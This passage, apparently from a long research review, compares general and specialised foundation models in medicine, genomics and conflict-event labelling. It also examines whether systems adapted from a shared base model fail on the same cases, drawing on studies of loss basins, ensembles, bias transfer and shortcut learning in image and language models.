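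Most of these gaps are tiny. The swelling task had 2,264 images, so a difference of 0.18 points would be about four images even if the researchers tested the models on all of them. RETFound also had an advantage in size, with 303 million parameters compared with about 28 million in the general model that did best overall.

The simplest baseline was a network with no pre-training, which learned only from the labelled images for the task. On average, these networks were 5 to 18 percentage points less accurate than the pre-trained models. In these tests, whether a model was pre-trained affected its accuracy far more than whether the pre-training images showed retinas or everyday subjects such as dogs and furniture.

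In pathology, where doctors examine tissue and cells under a microscope, even the "general" models are specialised by most standards. In *Do Foundation Models Truly Outperform Domain-Specific Models?*, Rabah and Serag (2026) compared seven general pathology models with three built for particular areas of pathology, using eleven datasets. For childhood leukaemia, the specialist model DinoBloom matched the leading general models and slightly beat them on several datasets. For grading prostate cancer, the general model UNI2-h consistently beat the specialist HistoEncoder, with AUROC scores of 95.6 to 97.7 against 90.8 to 96.4. There was no public specialist model for breast cancer to test.

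Rabah and Serag suggest that the specialist model did better on leukaemia because blood cells look so distinctive. They also found that models trained on one prostate or breast cancer dataset performed much worse when tested on another. For a hospital whose slides look different from the training data, this drop could matter more than which model scored higher on the original dataset.

### DNA and laboratory evidence

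Biologists have built foundation models that read DNA sequences instead of words. In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) tested 40 of them on 100 tasks. They used linear probing and scored each model on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

In six pairs of models closely matched in design and size, one model had trained only on human DNA and the other on DNA from many species. The broader models scored 0.018 higher on average. On tasks about a type of plant RNA, they scored higher in all six pairs, by an average of 0.034. Broader training helps here partly because it is more relevant, since the human-only models had not trained on any plant DNA.

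The case for training specifically on plants is weaker. PlantCaduceus, a plant model, scored 0.357 on the plant RNA tasks, the best result for any model with fewer than 300 million parameters. But LucaOne, a larger and more general biological model, scored 0.508. No general model closely matched the plant models in design and size, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of training on plant DNA.

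Specialising in the wrong data harms performance. In two matched comparisons, a model trained on microbes scored 0.084 lower on average than models trained on a wider range of species, and 0.222 lower at finding the places where cells cut and rejoin RNA. Nearly all of GENEB's task categories concern plants, animals and other organisms with complex cells, so its overall ranking is a poor guide for a biologist choosing a model to study bacteria.

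Small models sometimes came close to or beat much larger ones. MutBERT, which has 86 million parameters and was trained only on human DNA, scored 0.894 at telling DNA that codes for proteins from DNA that doesn't, while the leading model, with three billion parameters, scored 0.904. When the classifier had only ten labelled examples to learn from, MutBERT scored 0.748 and the larger model 0.694. Enformer, which learned from measurements of how human and mouse genes are regulated, beat much larger models at predicting where regulatory proteins attach to DNA. So the kind of measurement a model learns from can matter as much as the species it learns about.

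General models had a much bigger lead on questions about laboratory results. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Experts based the questions on published papers and real experiments, and most required interpreting images such as spectra or microscope pictures. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and the four science models 25.0%. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best science model 29.0%.

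All four science models come from the Intern-S series, so the result could reflect something about that series rather than specialisation. Han and colleagues did not match the models for size or training, and they acknowledge that their comparison can't isolate the effect of specialising. They work for Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models, which were among the general models tested.

The errors suggest why knowing more science may not have been enough. The most common error was failing to read an image precisely enough, for example to get an exact value from a graph. The next most common was ignoring what the image showed and answering from a familiar scientific pattern. Training on more scientific text might not fix the first problem and could worsen the second.

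### Rare cases

Average scores give little weight to rare cases, which are often the ones that specialists care about. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) shows how much an average can hide. It compares ConfliBERT, a language model pre-trained on writing about armed conflict, with ModernBERT, a newer general model that Meher fine-tuned on the same database of terrorist attacks. Both classifiers learned from earlier attacks and then had to label those from 2017 onwards by type.

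ConfliBERT labelled 79.3% of attacks correctly and the general model 75.5%. The gap was much larger for rare types of attack.

| Type of attack | Share of labels in the test | F1, ConfliBERT | F1, fine-tuned ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 35.9% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Kidnapping | 8.7% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Assassination | 7.4% | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Unarmed assault | 0.8% | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Barricade with hostages | 0.6% | 0.49 | 0.24 |
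| Hijacking | 0.4% | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Across all attack types, ConfliBERT correctly identified only 265 more cases than the general model, out of more than 32,000. But it found 98 of the 154 hijackings, while the general model found 40. A researcher could count bombings with either model and get nearly the same results, but would miss most hijackings with the general model.

Meher attributes this to the number of labelled examples. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of bombings can teach a general model what it needs, whereas 613 hijackings may be too few, so knowledge from specialised pre-training makes more difference. The explanation fits most of the table, but not assassinations, which had 18,575 training examples and still showed a sizeable gap. A model built on a general one can also avoid failing on rare types. ConflLlama, a version of the general model Llama fine-tuned to label conflict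 events, scored 0.63 on hijackings, although it was less accurate overall than the other two models.

Meher also tested six general models without fine-tuning, giving them only a list of the categories. On a sample of 2,000 attacks, the best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 65.9%, compared with 79.7% for ConfliBERT. The general models were all small or inexpensive, and Meher used a single plain prompt. Better instructions or a stronger model might narrow the gap, but the much smaller specialised model did clearly better under conditions similar to how many researchers would use these tools.

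An average can also hide important failures that are not rare. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026), clinicians wrote five difficult cases and listed what a good answer to each should contain, weighting each criterion from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). Three general models answered the cases, and clinicians decided which criteria each answer met.

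| Weight | Number of criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% | 34.1% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 41.7% |

Ismail and colleagues call this an inversion of clinical priorities, because the models met most of the trivial criteria and failed most of the critical ones. That contrast is real, but performance didn't fall steadily as the criteria became more important. Gemini and Claude did worse at weight 4 than at weight 5. The main difference is between a few easy items and everything else, and the models always met the criteria for style.

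In one case, a patient had been admitted to hospital with heart failure, but a blood marker of fluid overload had since fallen from 1,240 to 680, which suggested that excess fluid was no longer the problem. All three models missed this change and kept the original diagnosis, so even a long, mostly correct answer could have led a doctor to treat the wrong condition.

Five cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. The researchers also kept only cases on which the models averaged below 60%, so poor results were guaranteed. One case, about a woman with pre-eclampsia and asthma who was expecting twins, accounted for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that every model failed. Without that case, the share of critical criteria that all three models failed drops from 51% to 31% (22 of 70). No specialised model was tested, so there is no evidence that one would have done better.

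### What else differed between the models

An ideal test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were specialised. Few head-to-head tests come close, but we can often guess which model the other differences helped.

| Comparison | Other differences | Side they probably helped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence and three general models | Product design, prompting, source of the questions | Specialised |
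| MedGemma and Gemma on wounds | Penalties for hedged answers | General |
| RETFound and smaller image models | RETFound had about 11 times as many parameters | Specialised |
| Intern-S and 24 general models | Size, training and general ability | Probably general |
| ConfliBERT and ModernBERT | ModernBERT was newer and had far more pre-training text | General |

The results that go against these advantages are the most informative. ConfliBERT won with only 33 million tokens of specialist text, compared with the two trillion tokens used in ModernBERT's general pre-training. This is good evidence that a general model can miss something useful about a field. RETFound usually failed to win despite its size, which suggests that the smaller models had already learned most of what they needed for those tasks from ordinary pictures. By contrast, the wins for OpenEvidence and for the general models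 on laboratory questions could have come largely from differences unrelated to specialised knowledge.

Age is a particular problem because specialised models are often older than the general models they are compared with. Collecting data and training take time, and a better general model may be available by the time a team has adapted its base model. A comparison with that newer model then measures general progress as well as specialisation. Comparing a specialised model with its own base is a fairer test of the value of specialising, which is why the comparison of MedGemma and Gemma is useful. A buyer, however, needs to know which system works best now.

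Retrieval and prompting also make it harder to separate general models from specialised ones. A general model that can search medical journals has access to expertise that isn't in its weights. A specialised product may be little more than a general model with carefully chosen sources and instructions. If that product scores higher, experts may have contributed a great deal by choosing the sources, even though nobody changed the model.

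### When each side tends to win

Specialised systems do best when a field makes fine distinctions and a general model has few labelled examples to learn them from. ConfliBERT's advantage on hijackings is the clearest example. They also do well when a model has to answer from memory, as in the first MedMeta test, or when designers have built the whole product around how a profession works. The training experiments showed that specialised training can fall short if it comes too late or damages other abilities.

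General models do best when a task combines several skills, such as reading a graph, following an argument and applying some background knowledge. They also compete well with specialised models when there is plenty of labelled data or when they are given the right documents. Broad training helps most when it includes relevant material, which is why models trained on DNA from many species did better on plant tasks than those trained only on human DNA.

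The simple version of claim A, that general models do worse because they lack expertise, is wrong for many tasks. There is better support for a narrower version, that general models can miss distinctions that matter to specialists and that these errors may barely affect an average score. Finding them requires knowing which rare cases to test, which usually takes an expert in the field.

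## Controlled comparisons of systems built from one base model

To test claim B, that systems built on one base model fail together, researchers have to compare sets of systems that share a component with sets that don't. Head-to-head tests show which of two systems makes fewer mistakes, but not whether both make them on the same cases.

Bommasani and colleagues ran controlled comparisons of systems built from one base model in the 2022 paper that introduced H, the ratio of actual joint failures to the number expected by chance. They were testing their component-sharing hypothesis, which says that systems with shared components more often fail the same people. The components they tested were training data and the base model.

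They defend counting only people whom every system fails by citing the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that people in a just society must be able to relate to each other as equals. Missing out on one job doesn't prevent that, but being shut out of all of them might. They accept that in some settings, being refused by most employers or lenders may be bad enough to count.

### Sharing training data

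The data experiments used records that allow several predictions about the same person, and a failure is a wrong prediction. For 1,000 German credit contracts, one model predicted whether the loan was good or bad and another whether the amount was above 2,000. For US census records, three models predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. A third dataset covered 21,790 American law students.

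In one condition, the researchers trained all the models on a single random sample. In the other, they gave each model its own random sample of the same size. With two models and samples of 100 contracts, the first condition uses 100 contracts and the second uses 200. Each model gets the same amount of data either way, so the only difference is whether the models share training data. The researchers ran the experiment 25 times for each sample size and repeated it with four types of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

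Models that shared a sample generally had a higher H, although their error rates were almost the same as with separate samples. This could happen if a random sample of borrowers includes hardly any self-employed people. Two models trained on it will both have little data on the self-employed to learn from, and may be wrong about the same ones. A second sample would probably have different gaps.

If gaps like these cause the effect, it should shrink as samples grow, and in the census data it mostly did. But there were exceptions, including some where models with separate samples had the higher H, perhaps because a few cases can change H.

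In the census data, H was consistently higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. An auditor who compared only racial groups would have found almost no homogenisation. Since some people are probably hard for any model to predict, the difference in H between the two conditions is better evidence about sharing than H in either condition alone.

### Sharing a base model

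For images, Bommasani and colleagues used CLIP, a model with 150 million weights trained on a large collection of web images and text. They adapted it to CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, training one classifier to detect earrings and another to detect necklaces. They trained some pairs of classifiers with linear probing and others with full fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained further pairs on CelebA alone, using the same network design but starting from random weights.

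The language experiments adapted RoBERTa to four tasks: judging film reviews, sorting news stories, sorting Yahoo questions, and detecting hate speech on a forum. They compared probing, full fine-tuning and BitFit, which leaves 99.92% of the base model's weights unchanged.

Methods that leave more of the base model unchanged produce derivatives that share more, so the hypothesis predicts a ranking.

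| | Ranking from most to least homogeneous |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Probing, BitFit, fine-tuning, training from scratch |
| Images (no BitFit) | Training from scratch, probing, fine-tuning |
| Language (no training from scratch) | Probing, then BitFit and fine-tuning about equal |

The image result contradicts the most important part of the prediction. The classifiers with no base model had the highest H, both for individuals and for groups defined by hair colour or beards. But among the classifiers built on CLIP, probing produced a higher H than fine-tuning, as predicted.

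Probing also came out highest for language. BitFit was about the same as full fine-tuning, though it should have been close to probing if shared weights were what mattered. Probing may have come out highest because, unlike the other two methods, it has to use the base model's features unchanged. If those features barely represent a thin necklace, a classifier on top of them has little information for detecting it.

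The language experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem. The four datasets contain different texts, so the researchers could not follow individuals across classifiers. They instead grouped texts by whether they used more female words, more male words, or neither. A high H therefore means only that the four classifiers tended to do badly on the same group. The experiment also included no model trained from scratch, so it shows that the adaptation method matters but not whether sharing RoBERTa raised H.

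The image experiment originally had four tasks. Two of them, spotting glasses and spotting neckties, were so easy that no person was misclassified on all four tasks, which would have made H zero. The researchers dropped these two so that there would be some systemic failures. The results therefore come from two small tasks that are much simpler than reading a scan or assessing a loan. CLIP and RoBERTa are also old and small by current standards.

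### Why models trained from scratch failed together

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch learned the peculiarities of CelebA because they were trained on nothing else. CLIP had already been trained on far more images, which may have kept its derivatives from relying on those peculiarities. If so, sharing a base model is partly a way of sharing data, and it matters how well that data covers the cases the systems will handle.

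This is plausible, especially since the two models trained from scratch shared all of their training data. The experiment compared classifiers that shared only a dataset with classifiers that also shared a base model. It included no pair that shared neither, so the result doesn't show that models built on one base model fail together less than systems with separate data and no common base model.

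*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) offers some support for the explanation. It compared image models trained from scratch with models pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The pictures that only the fine-tuned model got wrong were mostly ambiguous, while those that only the model trained from scratch got wrong included many easy ones. A small dataset can leave gaps even in easy material, and a second model trained on the same dataset is likely to have many of the same gaps.

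But there are at least two other possible explanations. First, the models trained from scratch may not have finished learning. Bommasani and colleagues gave every method ten passes over the data to keep computing resources similar, but a network that starts from random weights usually needs more training than one that starts from CLIP. Neyshabur and colleagues trained their chest X-ray models for 400 passes when starting from scratch and 200 when fine-tuning.

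The second is that people often wear earrings and necklaces together. A model that can't detect small jewellery might predict both items from hair and clothes, and so get both wrong for the same people. CLIP's derivatives might avoid this simply because they can detect the jewellery.

Training the two models on separate halves of CelebA would help distinguish these explanations. H should fall if peculiarities of the shared dataset are the cause, but stay high if the models are undertrained or are relying on clothes. To isolate the effect of the base model, a researcher would also need to build each classifier on a different base model. Research on combining models has made that kind of comparison, beginning with why models fine-tuned from the same starting point turn out alike.

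### Models in the same basin

The loss landscape of a network with only two weights is like a map of hilly ground. Each point on the map is one possible setting of the weights, and the height of the ground there is the loss, or how badly the network performs. Training moves the network downhill. A basin is a low area where a straight line between any two points crosses no ridge.

Real networks have millions of weights, but researchers can still look for ridges. They take two trained models, mix their weights in different proportions, and test each mixture. If performance gets much worse partway between the two, there is a ridge.

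Neyshabur and colleagues mixed the weights of two models in varying proportions, using models trained on photographs, clip art, quick drawings and chest X-rays. When both models had been fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, performance did not drop between them, and some mixtures were slightly better than either model. Mixtures of two models trained from scratch performed clearly worse than the models themselves, even if both had started from the same random weights. So a shared starting point keeps models in one basin, a connected region of weights that perform well, only if pre-training has already brought the weights there. Fine-tuning then moves them around inside it.

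The weights of the fine-tuned models were also closer together. For clip art, the weights of two models trained from scratch were 4.6 times as far apart as those of two fine-tuned models, but for chest X-rays they were only 1.3 times as far apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the features of the fine-tuned X-ray models ranged from 0.16 to 0.82 depending on the layer, while X-ray models trained from scratch never scored above 0.05.

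Models fine-tuned on different kinds of picture, such as clip art and photographs, also seemed to share a basin. This suggests products for different fields could stay close to each other if they have the same base model. But these models all sorted pictures into the same 345 categories, so their tasks differed less than radiology and lending do. *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019) reports that fine-tuned models tend to stay near their starting weights when the new data resembles the pre-training data, so a model adapted to an unusual field may move further away.

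Companies often cannot choose which pre-trained copy of a large model to build on. *Ex Uno Pluria* (Nam and Lee, 2024) notes that providers usually release only one because each copy is so expensive to make.

### One base model or several

Two models can have similar weights and still make different mistakes. One way to test for this is to combine them into an ensemble, which averages their predictions. An ensemble does better than its members only if they don't all make the same mistakes, so comparing its accuracy with theirs gives an indirect measure of how much their mistakes overlap.

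The cleanest comparison comes from Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*. They pre-trained five base models with the same design on the same ImageNet pictures, but from different random starting weights. They compared ensembles of five models fine-tuned from one base model with ensembles of five models each fine-tuned from a different one. The individual models were equally accurate on average, so any difference between the ensembles should come from sharing the base model.

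The table shows results for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Diversity is the share of pictures on which two models give different answers, divided by the higher of their error rates and multiplied by 100.

| | Pre-training with labels | Pre-training without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single model | 84.47% | 85.96% |
| Accuracy of five models from one base | 85.65% | 87.33% |
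| Accuracy of five models from five bases | 86.82% | 88.10% |
| Diversity, one base | 60.21 | 66.25 |
| Diversity, five bases | 82.58 | 80.21 |

Two models built from the same base model disagreed on about 9% of pictures in the first column, compared with about 13% for two built from different base models. Using five base models doubled the benefit of combining models, from about 1.2 percentage points to 2.4. On two other tasks, the advantage of separate base models ranged from 0.17 points, where single models were already very accurate, to 2.42 points.

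This is good evidence for claim B, at least for image models. Derivatives of one base model were more alike than equally accurate derivatives of separate base models, even though all the base models had learned from the same pictures. However, the diversity score doesn't directly count shared failures. If one model mistakes a wolf for a fox and another mistakes it for a dog, their answers count as diverse, although both are wrong.

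An earlier study, *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020), covered 19 tasks with only 1,000 training images each. Ensembles from one base model with varied fine-tuning settings averaged 75.6%, and ensembles from several base models averaged 76.8%. Some of those base models had extra training on one part of the pre-training data. But ensembles of only general base models, which differed in their random starting weights, averaged 76.5%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on specialisation.

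Using several base models helped more on unfamiliar images. When Mustafa and colleagues trained ensembles on ImageNet and tested them on different or altered versions of its pictures, ensembles built from several base models scored 2.2 points higher on average. If this also holds in medicine, hospitals that share a base model might not notice their common weaknesses until they get a new scanner or see a different kind of patient.

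On specialised tasks, such as those using medical and satellite images, several base models gave no clear benefit. They averaged 85.8%, compared with 85.6% for one base model with varied settings. One base model averaged 86.8% when the researchers varied how they cropped and recoloured the training images. The researchers suspect that the standard image preparation suited these tasks badly, so the gain may come from better individual models rather than more varied ones.

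### Leaving the basin

If models are alike because they share a basin, a developer could try to push some of them out of it. Sadrtdinov and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning a model normally, then repeatedly raising the learning rate and training it again, adding a model to the ensemble each round. Small increases kept the models in the original basin, and large ones pushed them out.

For the base models pre-trained without labels, leaving the basin raised diversity on CIFAR-100 from 66.25 to 80.93, about the same as using separate base models. But the average accuracy of a single model fell from 85.96% to 82.52%, and the ensemble's accuracy fell from 87.33% to 85.60%, slightly below that of one ordinary fine-tuned model. The models had fitted the new training data too closely and lost much of the benefit of pre-training. Whether a better method could leave the basin without this loss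 is an open question.

Developers can get some variety while keeping a single base model. The researchers also fine-tuned one model normally and then used it as the starting point for several separate training runs. In five of six settings, this closed about 40% to 80% of the gap between ensembles from one base model and ensembles from five. In the sixth, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

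Companies that adapt the same model independently will probably use different training settings, which also helps. On a scene-recognition task, varying the settings and image alterations raised the accuracy of an ensemble built on one base model from 65.77% to 66.51%. An ensemble built on five base models, without this variation, reached 67.04%.

### How similar models can share fewer failures

These results seem to conflict with the CelebA experiment, in which derivatives of CLIP were less homogeneous than models trained from scratch. Part of the explanation is that pre-training makes models both more alike and more accurate. Two accurate models can make nearly all the same mistakes and still fail fewer people in common than two inaccurate models do.

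The error counts that Neyshabur and colleagues published for clip art illustrate this. Together with the accuracy figures, they imply a test set of about 14,600 pictures. The counts and this total are enough to calculate H and the correlation between the models' errors. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical.

| Pair of models | Errors by each model | Errors in common | H | Correlation |
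|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trained from scratch | 6,146 and 6,203 | 5,359 | 2.05 | 0.77 |
| Both fine-tuned from one base | 3,784 and 3,749 | 3,165 | 3.26 | 0.78 |
| One of each | 3,784 and 6,203 | 3,263 | 2.03 | 0.52 |

The fine-tuned pair shared 41% fewer errors than the pair trained from scratch. But its H was higher, because two models that accurate would share far fewer errors by chance. The correlations between the models' errors were almost the same in both pairs. So which pair is more homogeneous depends on the measure. For someone who needs at least one system to get their case right, the number of shared errors matters most. A clinic deciding how much to trust two systems that agree also needs to know how closely their errors are related.

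The last row shows why variety alone is a poor reason to choose a model. The mixed pair had the lowest correlation but shared slightly more errors than the fine-tuned pair, because the model trained from scratch was wrong so often. Replacing one of two good fine-tuned models with a worse model of separate origin wouldn't have reduced the number of pictures that both got wrong.

Pre-training improved performance much less on chest X-rays, so the similarity of the fine-tuned models is easier to see there. For four of the five medical conditions, pairs of fine-tuned models shared more errors than pairs trained from scratch. The largest difference was 9,416 shared errors against 8,497.

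Accuracy doesn't fully explain the conflict, though, since H was higher for models trained from scratch on CelebA and lower for them on clip art. The difference may come from the tasks. Both clip art models performed the same task, so a weakness in the base model could easily affect both in the same way. The CelebA classifiers detected different objects, and a base model that is bad at detecting necklaces may be fine at detecting earrings. If this is right, claim B applies more strongly to ten hospitals that use one base model to read the same type of scan than to ten unrelated products built on it.

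### Prompting and fine-tuning newer language models

Many companies now adapt language models with prompts or a small amount of fine-tuning. Recent studies have tested how much these methods can change a model's behaviour, but they measured the similarity of its answers, not shared failures.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied why chatbots give such similar answers to open-ended questions. Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on example instructions and answers, then training it further with ratings or rewards. The researchers asked two families of models 100 questions at each stage, repeating each question 50 times. After the fine-tuning on examples, a model's answers to the same question were already close to paraphrases of each other. The later stages made them only slightly more alike.

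To see whether the fine-tuning examples were responsible, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors were about the five test topics, which included time and doubt, but the model still favoured one image for four of the five. The researchers then added one odd food metaphor for each topic, such as one comparing time to a sandwich. The model did not adopt the food metaphors. When asked in the same words for a metaphor about time, it compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

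Adding one example that matched the model's existing favourite had a much bigger effect, raising the frequency of that image to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. An implausible metaphor for time became common only after the researchers had included it five to seven times. So if two companies lightly fine-tune the same base model on different data, both products may keep the base model's habits wherever the new data offers little to replace them. A hospital might need many examples of a local rule to override a more common one, but Fortier and colleagues didn't test medical decisions, which are very different from metaphors.

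Prompting may not make products built on one base model differ much. Fortier and colleagues found that some prompts can make a base model converge on its most likely answers without any fine-tuning. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave 42 models 30 questions in five wordings each, and the answers stayed fairly similar when the wording changed. Prompting, like probing, also leaves all of the base model's weights unchanged, and probing produced the highest H of any adaptation method in the experiments with CLIP and RoBERTa. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that prompted derivatives share more failures than fine-tuned ones. But a company's prompt often contains rules and documents as well as a question, and these could change the answers much more than rewording the question does.

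## Experiments that trace flaws from a base model into its descendants

Comparing several derivatives shows how alike they are, but rarely which of their shared mistakes came from the base model. To find that out, researchers find a flaw in a base model or plant one there, adapt the model to a new task, and check whether the flaw remains. If it does, they call this bias transfer. "Bias" here means any tendency to rely on a misleading cue, such as a person's gender or a logo in the corner of a picture.

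If flaws usually survive adaptation, models adapted from the same base model should fail on some of the same cases (claim B). If good data usually removes the flaws, developers can avoid many shared failures, but only if someone knows which flaws to look for.

### Planting a yellow square

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) planted a flaw in a base image model. They trained it on a version of ImageNet in which some of the dog pictures had a small yellow square added, which taught it to associate the square with dogs. They then adapted the model to other sets of pictures without the square. To test whether the flaw had survived, they added the square to pictures that the adapted model had labelled correctly and counted how many it then mislabelled.

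When the researchers froze the base model and trained only the final layer, the flaw survived on every new dataset they reported. Full fine-tuning weakened the flaw but did not remove it. Putting the square on more of the dog pictures made the base model more sensitive to it, but had no clear effect on the adapted models. The size of a flaw in a base model may therefore be a poor guide to its size in an adapted model.

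A very simple model shows how a flaw can survive. Suppose the model multiplies each feature of a picture by a weight and adds up the results. After each example, training adjusts the weight of a feature as follows:

**change in weight = −(learning rate) × (prediction − correct answer) × (value of the feature)**

If the feature is the yellow square and no picture in the new data has one, the feature's value is always 0, so the weight never changes. The model will react to the square as it did before, however long the developer fine-tunes it. In a real network, many features depend on the same weights, so fine-tuning may change the reaction to the square by accident.

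Salman and colleagues also tried to correct the flaw by adding the square at random to pictures of every category in the new data, so that the square no longer predicted the category. This removed the flaw when they trained all the weights, but some of it remained when they froze the base model.

Flaws of a more natural kind also survived fine-tuning. One base model learned from photographs in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people. After the researchers fine-tuned it on pictures of cats and dogs without any people, it was still highly sensitive to people, even when they trained all the weights. Another had learned to associate men with old age and women with youth. Fine-tuning it on equal numbers of old and young women didn't break the association. Adding equal numbers of old and young men didn't fully break it either, at least when the base model was frozen.

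Derivatives can also inherit flaws that nobody planted. Models trained on ImageNet associate yellow circles with tennis balls, and this affected derivatives that sorted pictures into ten categories, none of them tennis balls. Overlaying a yellow circle on the test pictures skewed the derivatives' answers, but not those of models trained from scratch. A base model can therefore pass on its own peculiarities even if it protects its derivatives from those of a small dataset, as CLIP may have done in the experiment with earrings and necklaces.

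### A shortcut in chest X-rays

A model shows a Clever Hans effect when it gets the right answer from an irrelevant cue. According to *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, the name comes from a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's posture and expressions.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looked for such shortcuts in base models trained without task labels. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025, but the figures below come from the 2024 preprint. The medical example simulates the start of the pandemic, when few scans of COVID-19 patients were available.

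1. The researchers took 2,597 chest X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had collected between 1992 and 2015, before COVID-19 existed. They added 535 scans from a public collection on the website GitHub, of which 342 showed COVID-19 and 193 did not.
2. They ran the scans through PubMedCLIP, a medical model that other researchers had made by fine-tuning CLIP on radiology images and their captions.
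3. They trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 from PubMedCLIP's features.
4. They tested it on 140 scans of patients who were not in the training data. Its accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over scans with and without the disease.
5. They then separated the test results by the source of the scans.

| Source of test scans | With COVID-19 | Without COVID-19 | False alarms among those without it |
|---|---|---|---|
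| NIH | 0 | 45 | 0% |
| GitHub | 70 | 25 | 40% |
| Both | 70 | 70 | 14% |

On the more varied GitHub scans, the classifier gave a false alarm for two out of every five patients without COVID-19, which would make it useless in a clinic. The overall score did not show this failure because it included the NIH scans, which were old and easy to recognise, and which the classifier always got right.

To look for the cause, the researchers used a method that identifies which parts of two images lead a base model to treat them as similar. PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 scans as similar largely because both had writing on them. A radiologist would look at the lungs, and would probably ask why scans from one source had more writing than scans from another.

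According to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where many of the researchers work, PubMedCLIP inherited this habit from CLIP. That is likely, since CLIP has it too. But PubMedCLIP was also trained to match medical images to captions, which may have rewarded reading text as well. Training a similar medical model without starting from CLIP would show how much of the habit was inherited.

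The example is weaker evidence about base models than it appears. The false-alarm rate of 40% comes from only 25 scans, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Diagnosis was also badly confounded with the source of the scans. A rule that labelled every GitHub scan as COVID-19 and every NIH scan as clear would have scored 82% on the same test. A classifier with a different base model might have failed in the same way, but the researchers didn't test one on these scans.

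Models built specifically to detect COVID-19 also had this problem. Imaging Technology News quotes Joseph Janizek of the University of Washington on "worst-case confounding", in which all the scans with the disease come from one source and all the others from another. A model can then learn to recognise the source instead of the disease. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how two medical students at the university, who were also doing doctorates in computer science, audited hundreds of models to see whether they relied on such cues. This kind of check calls for knowledge of both medicine and machine learning.

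Ordinary tests tend to miss these shortcuts because the test data usually comes from the same sources as the training data, so the shortcuts still work. The failure may appear only after the input changes. In a factory-inspection example, Kauffmann and colleagues changed the method used to shrink photographs. The new method improved the pictures but lowered the F1 score of PatchCore, a fault detector that uses features from a pre-trained image network, from 92 to 85.

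### Different base models, different shortcuts

Kauffmann and colleagues found stronger evidence in everyday pictures by comparing several base models on the same task. They trained simple classifiers on top of each base model to tell apart eight types of truck and 16 types of fish. They then tested the truck classifiers with a logo added to every picture, and the fish classifiers on a balanced set of pictures that all contained people. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

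| Base model | Trucks, original | Trucks, with logo | Fish, original | Fish, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Model trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo seriously affected only CLIP, which had learned by matching pictures to captions. Writing in a picture is often a good clue to its caption. The accuracy of SimCLR and Barlow Twins fell most on the pictures with people. These models had learned to recognise when two altered crops came from the same picture, and a person in the middle is usually enough to tell, even if the subject is a fish.

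This supports claim B, since an unusual logo could mislead many products built on CLIP and leave products built on the other models unaffected. But SimCLR and Barlow Twins shared a weakness although neither was built on the other, probably because their training methods are so similar. Companies that choose separate base models may therefore still share flaws. Avoiding CLIP could also reduce accuracy, since its classifier was slightly more accurate than the Barlow Twins one even with logos on every picture.

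A shared base model also lets developers repair a flaw in one place. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. Accuracy on trucks with logos rose to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures didn't fall. Every model later built on the repaired version could benefit, though one that needs to read road signs might perform worse. Existing products would keep the flaw until someone rebuilt them. Kauffmann and colleagues note that long gaps between releases and the cost of retraining can delay repairs even after a flaw is known.

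### Correcting a flaw with better fine-tuning data

A company that can't repair the base model may still be able to correct a flaw during fine-tuning. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, tested this by training all the weights of image models on small datasets.

They first trained a base model to tell men from women, which made it almost certain to be biased. For comparison, they trained three others to detect hats, fringes and chubbiness. They fine-tuned each of the four models on 1,024 celebrity photographs to detect 11 other attributes, then measured the gap between how often it wrongly reported an attribute for women and for men. The gap was larger with the gendered base model than with any of the other three for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), but not for the other seven.

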